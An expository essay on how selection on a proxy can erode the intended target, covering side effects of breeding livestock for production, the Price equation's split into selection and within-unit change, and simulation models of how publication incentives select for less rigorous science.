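Selection can also damage the health of the animals it favours. The review by Rauw and colleagues draws on more than 100 references about side effects of selection for production. These are some of its comparisons:

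| Animals and selection | Outcome | Selected animals | Comparison animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens, 1991 commercial strain against a 1957 random-bred strain | Mortality at 42 days | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| The same strains | Tibial dyschondroplasia, a leg-bone defect | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Broiler breeders, high-weight against low-weight line | Defective eggs | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Turkeys selected for 16-week weight, against a random-bred control | Mortality in a natural erysipelas outbreak | 11.8% | 1.6% |
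| Boars selected for lean growth, against unselected boars | Weak rear legs | 41.5% | 28.1% |
| Holstein cows, 20 years of selection for milk, against unselected cows | Days from calving to conception | 217 | 74 |
| Jersey cows, 17 years of selection for milk, against a control line | Days from calving to conception | 110 | 99 |

The evidence is strongest for poultry, which breeders selected intensely over short generations, almost entirely for body weight. But the 1991 and 1957 chickens came from different original populations, so selection may not explain the whole gap. The large difference among Holsteins comes from only 20 cows, and a 16-year experiment with 625 Holsteins found no significant difference in how the interval changed over time. Another pig experiment found no significant effect on front-leg soundness after five generations. Rauw and colleagues also set out to collect undesirable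 effects, so their review cannot show how often selection for production improved other traits, though they accept that such benefits probably exist.

Some studies may miss harm because the worst-affected animals drop out of the records. In an analysis of pigs selected for fast growth and low backfat, these traits had no clear genetic link with slow return to breeding among sows that farrowed again. The link appeared when the researchers assumed that sows culled after weaning a normal litter had failed to come back into heat. This assumption may be wrong for some sows, but leaving out the culled sows also biases the result.

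Breeders sometimes removed natural limits on selection. Male turkeys became so heavy that they injured hens during mating, which would eventually have stopped the heaviest males from leaving offspring. Breeders switched to artificial insemination and continued selecting for weight.

The breeders got the production they selected for. Broiler growth rose from 10 grams a day in 1960 to 45 in 1996, and selection accounts for about 85 to 90% of the increase in body weight. Weight failed as a measure only if the breeders also wanted healthy, fertile birds. Some may have known about the losses in health and fertility and accepted them.

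### Adding health and fertility to the score

Rauw and colleagues recommended a broader breeding goal that includes health and reproduction as well as production. In the worked example with the top 20%, suppose the breeder can measure the target directly and ranks animals by proxy score plus 0.36 times target score, both in standard deviations. The target would then stop falling, and the proxy's gain per generation would drop only from 0.50 to 0.42 standard deviations.

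Dairy breeders broadened their scores when declining fertility became clear around 2000, according to an animal-breeding textbook from Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch agricultural knowledge service. From about 2010, genomic selection, which predicts an animal's breeding value from its DNA, made it easier to improve several traits together. Egg producers also broadened their scores. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* lists mortality, feather quality and laying performance in group cages among the traits.

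The remedy has only partly worked. *Research in Reproduction*, a 2017 review, found little improvement in dairy fertility over the previous decade and estimated that about 60% of pregnancy attempts fail, though high yield may not be the only cause. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) still lists reduced fertility, lameness and udder infections as causes of unnecessary culling.

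A broader score can protect only the traits that somebody records, and recording disease is harder than weighing milk. Nordic countries register illnesses in their herds, so breeders there can select on those records. Rauw and colleagues expect traits outside the breeding goal to be the first to lose resources as production rises. They estimate that genetic trends in commercial herds may take five to ten years to change, even after breeders notice a side effect and change the score.

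## How does the Price equation separate selection from change within units?

In most real populations, some units spread at the expense of others while the units themselves also change. The Price equation splits the resulting change in the population's average into one part for each process. George Price, who published it in the early 1970s, believed that selection occurs well beyond biology, and *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) retells some of his examples. A shopper who picks the good apples from a grocer's stock selects for quality, since the apples in her basket are better on average than those in the shop. If handling the apples also bruises them, each apple gets worse, which is within-unit change.

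### Deriving the equation

Suppose unit i makes up a share qᵢ of the old population and has the value zᵢ on some trait. Its successors make up a share qᵢ′ of the new population and have an average value of zᵢ′. A successor can be a copy of the unit or the same unit a year later. The unit's relative fitness, wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ, is the factor by which its share grows. Relative fitness averages 1 across the old population because both sets of shares add up to 1. With Δzᵢ = zᵢ′ − zᵢ, the change in the population mean is

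$$\Delta\bar z = \sum q_i w_i (z_i + \Delta z_i) - \sum q_i z_i = \Big[\sum q_i w_i z_i - \sum q_i z_i\Big] + \sum q_i w_i \Delta z_i .$$

A covariance is the mean of a product minus the product of the means. Since w has a mean of 1, the bracket is the covariance of w and z, and so

$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

The first term measures selection, and it is positive if units with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) points out that this term equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating fitness to the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. This holds even if the true relationship is curved. The term is zero if the units are all alike, because there is nothing to select between.

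The second term, within-unit change, is the average difference between units and their successors, weighted by fitness. Biologists usually call it transmission. As *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains, a parent that reproduces little contributes little to this term, however much its offspring differ from it.

The equation groups successors by their origin rather than their own traits. If a student leaves a careful laboratory and sets up a quick one, the new laboratory counts as a change within the careful laboratory's line, not as growth in the share of laboratories that were already quick.

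### The proxy and the target

The same fitnesses apply to every trait, so one can write the equation once for the proxy M and once for the target G:

$$\Delta\bar M = \mathrm{Cov}(w, M) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta M), \qquad \Delta\bar G = \mathrm{Cov}(w, G) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta G).$$

Suppose fitness increases linearly with the proxy M, so that w = 1 + b(M − M̄) with b > 0. Selection then changes the mean proxy by b Var(M), which cannot be negative, and the mean target by b Cov(M, G), where G is the target. If the proxy and target covary negatively, selection raises the mean proxy and lowers the mean target.

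In the funder's cut among the hundred laboratories, the second term is zero. The 80 surviving laboratories each have a relative fitness of 1.25, and the 20 that closed each have a relative fitness of 0. The covariance of fitness with papers per year is +0.5, and its covariance with runs per experiment is −0.125. These covariances equal the total changes in the two averages.

Selection lowers the target when the target covaries negatively with fitness, and this can happen even if the funder rewards the target directly. Suppose rigour and paper count have a correlation of −0.6. With the other trait held fixed, an extra standard deviation of papers adds 0.3 to a laboratory's relative fitness, and an extra standard deviation of rigour adds 0.1. The selection term for rigour is then 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.08 standard deviations. The reward for rigour slows the decline, but it would have to reach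 0.18 to stop it.

### Three laboratories

In a hypothetical field of three laboratories, a laboratory's rigour is the share of its experiments that it repeats before publishing. A funder counts each laboratory's papers, and each laboratory leaves successors in proportion to its paper count.

| | Careful laboratory | Middling laboratory | Quick laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
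| Papers per year | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Relative fitness | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Successors' rigour | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

Mean rigour is 0.6 at the start. The selection term is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.6 + 1.5 \times 0.3}{3} - 0.6 = 0.5 - 0.6 = -0.10.$$

Each laboratory's successors are 0.03 more rigorous than it was, so the within-unit term is +0.03. The total change is −0.07, so mean rigour falls to 0.53 even though everyone who took over or copied a laboratory did slightly better work than their predecessor. If the successors publish as much as their predecessors, the mean paper count rises from 4 to about 4.67.

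A second field starts with the same three laboratories, but its funder treats them equally. Every laboratory cuts its rigour by 0.07.

| | Selection | Within-unit change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First field | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.07 |
| Second field | 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

A survey that recorded only average rigour would show a fall from 0.60 to 0.53 in both fields. Telling the fields apart requires knowing which new laboratories came from which old ones. Equal funding would let average rigour rise by 0.03 in the first field, provided that successors still improved as before, but it would change nothing in the second, where funding is already equal.

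### Imperfect inheritance

The breeder's equation from the previous section is a special case of Price's, as Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, shows. Divide an animal's trait into a part g that it passes on and a part ε that it doesn't, such as the effect of good feed. If its offspring average g, the within-unit change is −ε, and the total is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) - \mathrm{Cov}(w, \varepsilon) = \mathrm{Cov}(w, g).$$

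This is the heritability times the selection differential for the trait the breeder selects on, and the correlated response for any other trait.

In the earlier example of breeding from the top 20%, the chosen parents averaged 0.165 standard deviations above the old mean on the target, and their offspring averaged 0.126 below it. The selection term is therefore +0.165 and the within-unit term is −0.291. The within-unit term is negative because the offspring did not inherit their parents' good conditions. Someone who saw only the two terms could wrongly conclude that selection was helping and that the animals were getting worse for some other reason.

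When an institution filters people by score and then rescores those who remain, their scores drop because of regression to the mean. In the Price equation, this drop also counts as negative within-unit change, even though nobody is trying less hard.

There is another way to make the split. Frank derives the alternative

$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z') + \mathrm{E}(\Delta z),$$

which uses the successors' values in the covariance and does not weight the second term by fitness. For the animals in the example, the covariance is now −0.126 and the second term is zero, so the entire decline counts as selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha strongly prefers this version because it puts every effect of fitness in one term. Frank thinks that each version suits different problems. For example, very sick animals might have had unusual offspring if they had bred. If they never breed, the unweighted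 average still includes a change that never happens in the population.

Both versions give −0.10 for selection and +0.03 for change within units in the three laboratories, because every line changes by the same amount. But if the careful laboratory's successors had gained 0.09 and the others nothing, the standard version would give −0.10 and +0.015, while the alternative would give −0.115 and +0.03. A claim that selection caused some percentage of a decline is therefore incomplete without the version used to calculate it.

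### An identity, not a causal model

The derivation uses only definitions, so the equation holds for any two populations whose members can be linked, and it cannot predict anything by itself. Theorists on both sides accept the algebra but disagree about how much it helps. A group led by the theorist Matthijs van Veelen compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner replies that a child learning football does need to be told this, and that the equation is similarly useful as a general definition of selection. Frank, who says he was probably the first to call the equation a mathematical tautology, does not consider that a criticism. The equation is useful here because it requires people to specify the units and how they are linked before blaming selection for a decline.

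*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* uses songs that people pass on to one another to show that the Price equation does not predict future change. Its two terms restate known changes in the songs, and both may differ in the next cultural generation. Projecting the three laboratories forward therefore requires further assumptions. Suppose each line keeps growing at the same rate relative to the others and keeps gaining 0.03 in rigour. As the quick line takes over, less variation remains, and the selection term shrinks from −0.10 to −0.07 in the second round and about −0.05 in the third. From the fourth round, average rigour would start to rise. If instead some students of the quick laboratory cut their rigour further and so published more, the first-round figures would be the same, but there would be new variation to select on and the decline could continue.

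A covariance between fitness and rigour does not show that one affected the other. The careful laboratory may have shrunk because its head fell ill. With only three laboratories, an accident like this could produce the whole selection term. Gardner notes that using each unit's expected fitness, instead of the number of successors it actually left, removes the effect of chance, but estimating expected fitness requires a model or many more observations.

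Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that the same algebra underlies a method economists use to study wage gaps. They divide the gap between two groups into a part due to differences in, say, education, and a part due to differences in how education relates to pay. The second part may reflect discrimination, but the arithmetic cannot establish that. Frank argues that a causal reading begins only when someone chooses a counterfactual, meaning what would have stayed fixed and what would have differed. In the first field, reading −0.10 as the fall that would have occurred without any within-unit change assumes that relative fitness would have been the same. This would be wrong if, for example, the small improvements in rigour had helped some laboratories to win funding. (Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*,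 extends the same split to learning algorithms.)

The equation also has no term for intent. If the quick laboratory in the first field skips repeat runs to score well, and then spreads, its gaming shows up in the selection term. In the second field, the cut of 0.07 might be gaming, but it might equally come from a sincere belief that new equipment makes repeat runs unnecessary. The two terms therefore don't separate gaming from innocent decline. Even a within-unit term of zero doesn't prove that behaviour was fixed, because some laboratories may have become more careful while others became less so.

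### Choosing the unit

The split also depends on what counts as a unit, as with the laboratory head who replaced careful assistants with quick ones. If every laboratory in the second field had cut its rigour that way, and the newcomers had copied the quick assistants, the whole fall of 0.07 would be within-unit change when laboratories are the units but selection when assistants are.

Price's equation can handle both levels together. When units belong to groups, the selection term divides into a part between groups and a part within them:

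$$\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) = \mathrm{Cov}(W, Z) + \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{within}}(w, z)\big],$$

where W and Z are the average fitness and average trait value of each group, and larger groups get more weight. Muir kept or rejected his caged hens by whole families, so his choices created no covariance within cages. All of the selection he imposed was between them.

But selection between groups, in this sense, doesn't require that groups affect their members' fitness. Suppose one university has two laboratories with rigour 0.9 and 0.6, another has two with rigour 0.6 and 0.3, and relative fitness depends only on a laboratory's own rigour, as in the earlier table. Total selection is −0.075. Half of it is between universities, because the second university's laboratories are quicker on average and therefore have higher average fitness. Moving a laboratory from one university to the other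 would not change its fitness.

Contextual analysis would treat this case differently, using a regression to estimate how a laboratory's fitness depends on its own rigour and, separately, on the average rigour at its university. Here the coefficient for the university average is zero, so there is no group effect by this method. Okasha presents contextual analysis as an alternative to the Price equation. Frank disagrees, because one can put the regression into the equation's covariance term. Gardner objects that contextual analysis still treats the individual as the unit, so it doesn't describe group selection in the traditional sense.

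Contextual analysis is the better method for finding out whether a change in university policy would help, while the split between and within groups shows where the population's make-up shifted. The regression also needs the right form. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* shows that descriptions derived from a generalized Price equation can include too few or too many terms, as ordinary statistical models can.

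### Newcomers without ancestors

Exit causes no difficulty, because a unit that leaves no successors has a fitness of zero. Entry is harder. The equation links every member of the new population to at least one member of the old one, which leaves no place for a laboratory founded by someone from outside the field. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, solve this by allowing any pattern of links, including none, with the Price equation as a special case. In Frank's simplified version, a fraction p of the new population has no ancestors and an average trait value of z*. Then

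$$\Delta\bar z = (1-p)\big[\mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)\big] + p\,(z^* - \bar z).$$

If a fifth of the laboratories in the first field's new population came from outside and had a rigour of 0.8, the total change would be 0.8 × (−0.07) + 0.2 × 0.2, or −0.016. The newcomers would offset most of the decline among the lines already in the field. Anyone who assigned the newcomers to existing laboratories would misread their higher rigour as improvement within those laboratories.

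### The economists' version

Economists use a similar split to study why an industry becomes more productive. Its plants may each improve, or production may move from less productive plants to more productive ones. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) notes that some economists have used Price's equation itself to model how firms evolve. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, review studies that start from an industry index

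$$P = \sum s_e\,p_e,$$

where pₑ is the productivity of plant e and sₑ is its share of the industry, for example its share of output. The studies then divide the change in P into growth within plants and the effects of shifting shares, including entry and exit.

An invented industry shows how this works. Its productivity index rises from 86 to 100.

| Plant | Share before | Productivity before | Share after | Productivity after |
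|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 100 | 0.6 | 110 |
| B | 0.3 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| C | 0.2 | 60 | closed | closed |
| D | not yet open | not yet open | 0.2 | 90 |

Of the 14-point rise, 5 points come from productivity growth within plant A, weighted by its old share. The shift of production from B to A adds 2 points, measured at their old productivities. Plant C had been 26 points below the industry average, and its closure adds 5.2 points. Plant D is 4 points above the old average, and its entry adds 0.8. The remaining point is a cross term that arises because A became both more productive and larger.

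The two versions of the Price equation assign the cross term differently. The standard version weights changes by the new shares, so it would add the point to growth within plants, making that 6 of the 14 points. The alternative weights changes by the old shares, so it would add the point to reallocation. Growth within plants therefore accounts for 43% or 36% of this industry's growth, depending on the choice of version, which can't be made from the data.

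Real studies have the same problem. Foster and colleagues report that the contribution of reallocation varies over time and between industries, and is somewhat sensitive to subtle differences in measurement and in the method used to split the change. They also found that selection and learning have more time to create differences between plants over a longer period.

The share of job flows attributed to plants opening and closing depends heavily on the period measured. Foster and colleagues cite studies in which plant closures account for about 20% of the jobs lost in American manufacturing from one year to the next, and new plants for about 15% of the jobs created. Over five years, each share is about 40%. If a plant opens and then grows for four years, its first-year jobs count as entry in annual data and the jobs it adds later count as expansion, but all of them count as entry in five-year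 data.

Some evidence suggests that markets select on productivity. Less productive plants are more likely to close, even after accounting for size and age, and highly productive plants tend to stay that way. However, a plant's growth rate is partly temporary, and plants that have just grown unusually fast tend to grow more slowly afterwards. A plant that survives a bad year may therefore seem to have improved when its luck has just returned to normal, and the Price equation would count that recovery as growth within the plant.

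## Can honest scientists be selected into doing worse science?

The Price equation cannot predict a decline without assumptions about how laboratories produce papers, which laboratories leave successors, and how much successors differ from the laboratories they copy. Smaldino and McElreath specify these assumptions in a computer model of 100 laboratories. No laboratory in the model cheats or changes its methods after it opens. The quality of research still falls, because careless laboratories publish more and laboratories that publish more leave more successors.

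### How the model works

Three numbers describe each laboratory. Its power, W, is the chance that it gets a positive result when it tests a true hypothesis. Its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and represents how much care the laboratory takes to avoid false positives (positive results for false hypotheses). Its replication rate is the share of its investigations that retest a published claim.

Power here covers the whole research process, not just the statistical test. A laboratory could reach perfect power by declaring every hypothesis true, but it would then be wrong about all the false ones. Smaldino and McElreath therefore assume that the false-positive rate α rises with power and falls with effort:

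$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1 - W)\,e}.$$

Effort also takes time. In each time step, a laboratory begins an investigation with probability

$$h = 1 - 0.2\,\log_{10} e.$$

Each step then runs as follows:

1. Every laboratory that begins an investigation picks either a new hypothesis or a published one, depending on its replication rate. A new hypothesis is true with probability b, the base rate, which is 0.1 in all the runs.
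2. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. They publish all replications, whatever the outcome.
3. A laboratory earns 1 point for a new finding and 0.5 for a replication. If another laboratory confirms one of its findings, it gains 0.1 points. If the replication fails, it loses 100.
4. The model draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten and copies the one with the most points.

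The copy starts with no points and inherits its parent's power, effort and replication rate. Each trait that is free to evolve has a 1% chance of mutating, typically by about 1 for effort and 0.01 for the other two. Mutations raise a trait as often as they lower it, so a steady trend has to come from selection, unless the trait is close to its upper or lower limit.

### Why careless laboratories publish more

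A laboratory that studies only new hypotheses publishes, on average,

$$h\,[\,bW + (1-b)\,\alpha\,]$$

papers per step. With a power of 0.8 and a base rate of 0.1, the formulas give these results:

| Effort | Investigations per step | False-positive rate | Share of positive results that are false | Papers per step | True findings per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 36% | 0.078 | 0.050 |
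| 40 | 0.680 | 0.09 | 50% | 0.109 | 0.054 |
| 15 | 0.765 | 0.20 | 69% | 0.199 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 88% | 0.68 | 0.080 |

A laboratory with the lowest effort publishes nearly nine times as much as one with an effort of 75. Working faster accounts for a factor of only 1.6, and the remaining factor of 5.4 comes from extra positive results, all of them false.

The careless laboratory also publishes more true findings per step, though mixed in with many false ones, because in the model a laboratory can cut its effort without losing power. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that this assumption is unexpected from a pure signal-detection perspective, since noisier experiments should also miss more true effects. They argue that researchers can keep power high by choosing their analysis after seeing the data.

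The careless laboratory's advantage depends heavily on what share of new hypotheses are true. If half were true, it would publish 2.8 times as much as the careful one, but if only one in a hundred were true, it would publish almost 19 times as much. Fields that test unlikely hypotheses should therefore be the most vulnerable to this kind of selection.

Smaldino and McElreath believe their conclusion holds as long as negative results are harder to publish or lower effort speeds up a laboratory's output. The formulas support this. If journals published negative results as readily as positive ones, the careless laboratory would still have its 1.6-fold advantage from speed. If effort took no time, it would still have its 5.4-fold advantage from false positives, and if both were true, it would have no advantage.

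### What happened in the runs

Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of the model 50 times, for a million steps. They began without replication, setting effort at 75 and letting power evolve. Power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so laboratories found support for every hypothesis they tested, including the 90% that were false. Smaldino and McElreath call this case unrealistic because no research group could get away with it. Institutions can also measure some parts of power, such as sample size, and insist on them.

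False positives are harder for reviewers to detect. In the next runs, power stayed at 0.8 and effort could evolve. As effort fell toward its minimum, the share of published findings that were false rose.

These runs show the direction of change but not its speed. One laboratory closes per step, so a laboratory lasts 100 steps on average, and a million steps is 10,000 laboratory lifetimes. If a real laboratory lasts 30 years, that is 300,000 years. The model is slow partly because mutations are rare and small. A laboratory with an effort of 74 publishes only about 0.6% more than one with an effort of 75, a difference that luck would usually hide within a single lifetime. Real laboratories probably differ by much more, which would speed up selection.

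Smaldino and McElreath then added replication, with a 100-point penalty for a finding that failed to replicate. They tested fixed replication rates of up to half of all investigations. High rates slowed the decline in effort but did not stop it.

To find out why, they built a simpler version without evolution, in which half the laboratories had an effort of 75 and half an effort of 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories scored higher on average, but the highest scores belonged to careless laboratories that had escaped punishment by luck.

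An invented example shows why the top scores matter more than the average. Suppose laboratories earn one point per paper, and careful ones publish 8 papers in a lifetime while careless ones publish 20. One in five careful laboratories and three in five careless ones lose 100 points for a failed replication. The average score is then −12 for careful laboratories and −40 for careless ones. But if the model draws five of each and copies the highest scorer, there is a 92% chance that at least one careless laboratory has avoided the penalty and will win with 20 points. A rule that copied laboratories according to their group's average score would favour the careful ones.

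The penalty also deters less than its size suggests. In the full model, laboratories choose claims to replicate at random from a literature of up to a million results. A hundred laboratories need at least 10,000 steps to publish that many, but each laboratory lasts only about 100 steps. Once the literature is full, fewer than one in a hundred of its results should therefore come from a laboratory that is still open and can lose points. Smaldino and McElreath describe their assumptions as extremely favourable to replication, which is true of the penalty's size but not of the random choice of targets. Their runs leave open whether replicating new papers promptly would work better.

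### The independent replication

In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model in another programming language from its published description. The programmer did not look at the original code until the first version was finished, and the original authors joined only later to discuss the results. The runs with evolving power and evolving effort ended within 1% of the original values. The runs with fixed replication rates and the simpler version without evolution showed the same patterns as the original.

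One result did not match. Smaldino and McElreath had also let the replication rate evolve from 1%. They reported that it rose slowly to about 8% while effort collapsed, and they attributed the rise to weak selection for replication. Kohrt and colleagues traced the mismatch to a coding error. When a laboratory chose what to investigate, the original program always used the starting rate instead of the laboratory's own, so a laboratory's replication rate had no effect on its points and selection could not act on it. The rate rose only because it could not mutate below zero, which cut short many downward mutations from 1% but almost no upward ones. In the Price equation, this copying bias would count as within-unit change rather than selection.

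With the error corrected, the replication rate rose to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then fell again. It rose because, at an effort of 75, investigating a new hypothesis has a one in eight chance of producing a paper and so earns 0.125 points on average, while a replication always earns 0.5. Journals publish replications whatever the outcome, so effort only slows a replicating laboratory down, and selection reduces it. The rate fell again because, once effort is below about 3.6, more than half of new hypotheses give positive results and, leaving aside bonuses and penalties, investigating them earns more than replicating.

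Effort still collapses in the corrected model, so the original conclusion holds. But replication contributes to the early decline instead of counteracting it. When replications are rewarded for being published, without checking how well they were done, careless work can raise the number of replications too.

### If the scientists themselves are not selected

*Publish or Perish* (Mancoridis, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) presents a model with a more hopeful conclusion. It treats science as a row of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Each machine stands for a hypothesis, which scientists test by pulling the arm. In each generation, ten scientists make ten pulls each. Each scientist then reports everything they observed on one machine, choosing the one whose results would most change the published record. A publisher accepts a fifth of the reports.

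Mancoridis and colleagues varied how much the publisher favoured reports with more data, surprising reports and positive reports. Favouring surprising or positive reports made the record less accurate, and a slight preference for surprising reports reduced accuracy more than a slight preference for positive ones. Favouring reports with more data made little difference.

They also ran the model for 50 generations with a publisher that gave equal weight to data and surprise. When the machines paid out between 30% and 70% of the time, the record at first became less accurate, because early flukes got published. Later reports corrected these flukes, and the record eventually approached the truth for every payout rate they tried.

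The Princeton model differs from Smaldino and McElreath's mainly because publication has no effect on who does science. The publisher selects reports, but scientists in every generation sample in the same way and report their data honestly. As honest data accumulate, they dilute early errors, whereas in the 2016 model each generation of laboratories produces worse data than the one before. The Princeton model therefore supports the idea that science corrects itself only if its methods don't deteriorate in the meantime.

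### Lotteries, negative results and peer review

Several scholars have proposed that funders award grants by lottery. This could save researchers' time, reduce bias and help risky projects. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) tested whether it would also protect rigour. A month later, *Correction to ‘Open science and modified funding lotteries’* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) restored wording that the journal's staff had changed without the authors' approval. It reports no error in the model.

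The model still copies productive laboratories but adds funding. Each of 100 laboratories starts with enough money for ten studies and then needs grants. At each step, ten randomly chosen laboratories apply for a grant and one receives it. Statistical power is fixed at 0.8, the false-positive rate starts at 0.05 and evolves, and rigour takes no extra time.

When the grant went to the applicant with the most papers, false positives increased without check. Awarding it at random slowed the increase but led to the same result. Equal funding removed selection completely among the three laboratories in the previous section because funding determined which of them left successors. Here, a lottery evens out how many studies laboratories can afford, but the model still copies the laboratories with the most papers, and careless laboratories get more papers from each study.

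Giving every grant to the applicant with the lowest false-positive rate kept false-positive rates low, especially when grants were small and laboratories had to keep winning them. With very large grants, methods could still deteriorate, because luck largely determined which laboratories won grants early, and among those winners the less rigorous ones published more.

Smaldino and colleagues also tested two reforms to publishing. Let p be the chance that a journal publishes a negative result, and q the chance that reviewers block a wrong one. A study of a false hypothesis then leads to a paper with probability

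$$\alpha(1 - q) + (1 - \alpha)\,p.$$

This increases with α whenever p + q is less than 1, so selection then favours false positives. Either reform alone would have to be perfect to remove the advantage. This matches the simulations, in which publishing negative results helped only when they were almost as easy to publish as positive ones, and peer review helped only when it was nearly perfect. A 60% success rate on both should be enough to favour rigour under the formula. Smaldino and colleagues found that the two effects roughly add together, but false-positive rates in the laboratories stayed high for most combinations.

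Very good but imperfect peer review improved the published literature without improving the laboratories. Reviewers blocked many wrong results, but laboratories that submitted more positive results still published more. Anyone judging the field by its journals would not have seen that its laboratories were no better.

The most practical remedy they tested was a modified lottery, which excludes laboratories above some false-positive rate and draws at random from the rest. Excluding only laboratories with a rate of at least 30% often cut the share of false findings by 60% compared with a pure lottery. But selection can still push laboratories' false-positive rates up toward the cut-off. If journals publish no negative results and reviewers block nothing, 77% of positive results are false at a false-positive rate of 30%. A large improvement therefore probably also requires better publishing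 practices. Giving about a fifth of grants to the most rigorous laboratories and the rest at random also helped.

In both schemes, the benefit comes from the rigour requirement, not the lottery. The model's funder can see each laboratory's true false-positive rate, but a real funder would need a proxy, such as an audit or a reviewer's opinion. Smaldino and colleagues admit that rigour is hard to assess and that laboratories could game automated checks. They also expect the remedies to work less well if rigour slows laboratories down, as it did in the 2016 model.

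### If effort finds better hypotheses

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort cannot help a laboratory choose what to test. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed this assumption. Their laboratories can work out theory or read widely before an experiment, which makes their hypotheses more likely to be true. The chance that a hypothesis is true is

$$\frac{b_0 + b_1(e - 1)}{e},$$

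which rises from b₀ at the lowest effort toward b₁ at very high effort.

In simulations without replication, laboratories evolved toward minimal effort whether 1% or 25% of their hypotheses were true. But when laboratories could raise that share from 1% toward 25% by working harder, effort rose and false positives became rare. Easy access to good hypotheses did not protect rigour, because laboratories could keep them while cutting effort.

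Suppose that even the most careful laboratory has a false-positive rate of 4%, that true hypotheses always test positive, and that effort takes as much time as in the 2016 model.

| Effort | Chance that a hypothesis is true | False-positive rate | Papers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 13% | 7.8% | 0.186 |
| 4 | 19% | 5.3% | 0.205 |
| 7 | 22% | 4.7% | 0.210 |
| 20 | 24% | 4.2% | 0.200 |

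A laboratory with an effort of 7 publishes less if it cuts back slightly, because it tests more false hypotheses and still correctly rejects most of them. Selection therefore keeps effort near 7, where about one positive result in seven is false. But a laboratory that makes no effort and calls every hypothesis true publishes almost five times as much.

Good science is thus stable against small changes but not large ones. Mutations in the simulations were small, so laboratories could not jump from good science straight to the lowest effort. A real field might not have this protection, since a newcomer could bring in a much less careful method from elsewhere and others could copy it. But a laboratory that found support for every hypothesis would attract suspicion, which the model leaves out. Stewart and Plotkin warn that low-effort science is probably a stable outcome in every field.

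Their result also requires good enough methods. If theory can raise the share of true hypotheses to at most 25%, good science is stable without replication only if careful work can reduce the false-positive rate to about 8% or less. With better theory, that rate can be higher.

Replication alone could not prevent the decline in this model either, but a low fixed rate made good science stable under more conditions. If laboratories could set their own replication rates and failed replications carried a heavy penalty, selection almost eliminated replication. Very high replication rates could push a field back to low effort. As in Kohrt and colleagues' corrected runs, a laboratory that mostly replicates gains nothing from being careful, because its results will be published anyway.

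### If scientists care about the target

Smaldino and McElreath's model leaves out the satisfaction scientists get from being right. Braganza included this motive in a model of 100 competing agents, who could be scientists or members of any other system that ranks people by a proxy. Each agent has a practice, represented by an angle θ. An agent who puts in effort e produces e cos θ of the proxy and e cos(γ − θ) of the target, where γ is the angle between the proxy and the target. In the main case γ is 45 degrees, so a unit of effort aimed entirely at the proxy yields 1 unit of proxy and 0.71 of target, while a unit aimed entirely at the target yields 0.71 of proxy and 1 of target.

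Agents can choose how hard they work but not their practices. They weigh effort against their competitive rank and, if they care about it, their contribution to the target. Agents whose proxy output falls below a threshold risk losing their place to a copy of an agent above it. The copy inherits its parent's practice with a small random change.

When agents cared only about rank, practices shifted toward the proxy, as in the 2016 model. When agents also cared about the target, practices stopped shifting before they were aimed entirely at the proxy. Agents with the most proxy-oriented practices knew they contributed less to the target, so they were less motivated to work. They then produced too little of the proxy to survive, even though each unit took them less effort. Fiercer competition made practices reach this stopping point sooner but hardly changed where it was.

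This mechanism works only if motivation affects output. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, motivation could not help a careful laboratory publish more. Braganza gives every agent the same concern for the target, so selection cannot change how much they care. His model doesn't show whether that concern would persist if it varied between people and passed from supervisor to student.

Braganza's model combines selection with changes in behaviour, because its agents adjust their effort to the competition. In one variation, agents could also choose their practices, which then settled about twice as far from the pure proxy as when agents could only inherit them. Agents who cared about the target chose practices that served it better, so in this model deliberate choice did less damage than selection on inherited habits.

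## Does the record of science show such selection?

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, honest laboratories evolve toward careless work because their methods differ, careless methods bring more success, and new laboratories inherit the methods of old ones. Real laboratories also seem to differ in their methods and to pass them on to new ones, at least in part. The evidence on whether careless work brings more success is mixed, and no study appears to have measured all three conditions in the same laboratories.

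### Do methods vary?

In economics, signs of p-hacking vary with the research method. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting those that give a statistically significant result, usually one with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. In *Methods matter*, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes report more p-hacking in articles that use instrumental variables than in articles on randomised trials. Instrumental variables are used to estimate causal effects without a randomised experiment.

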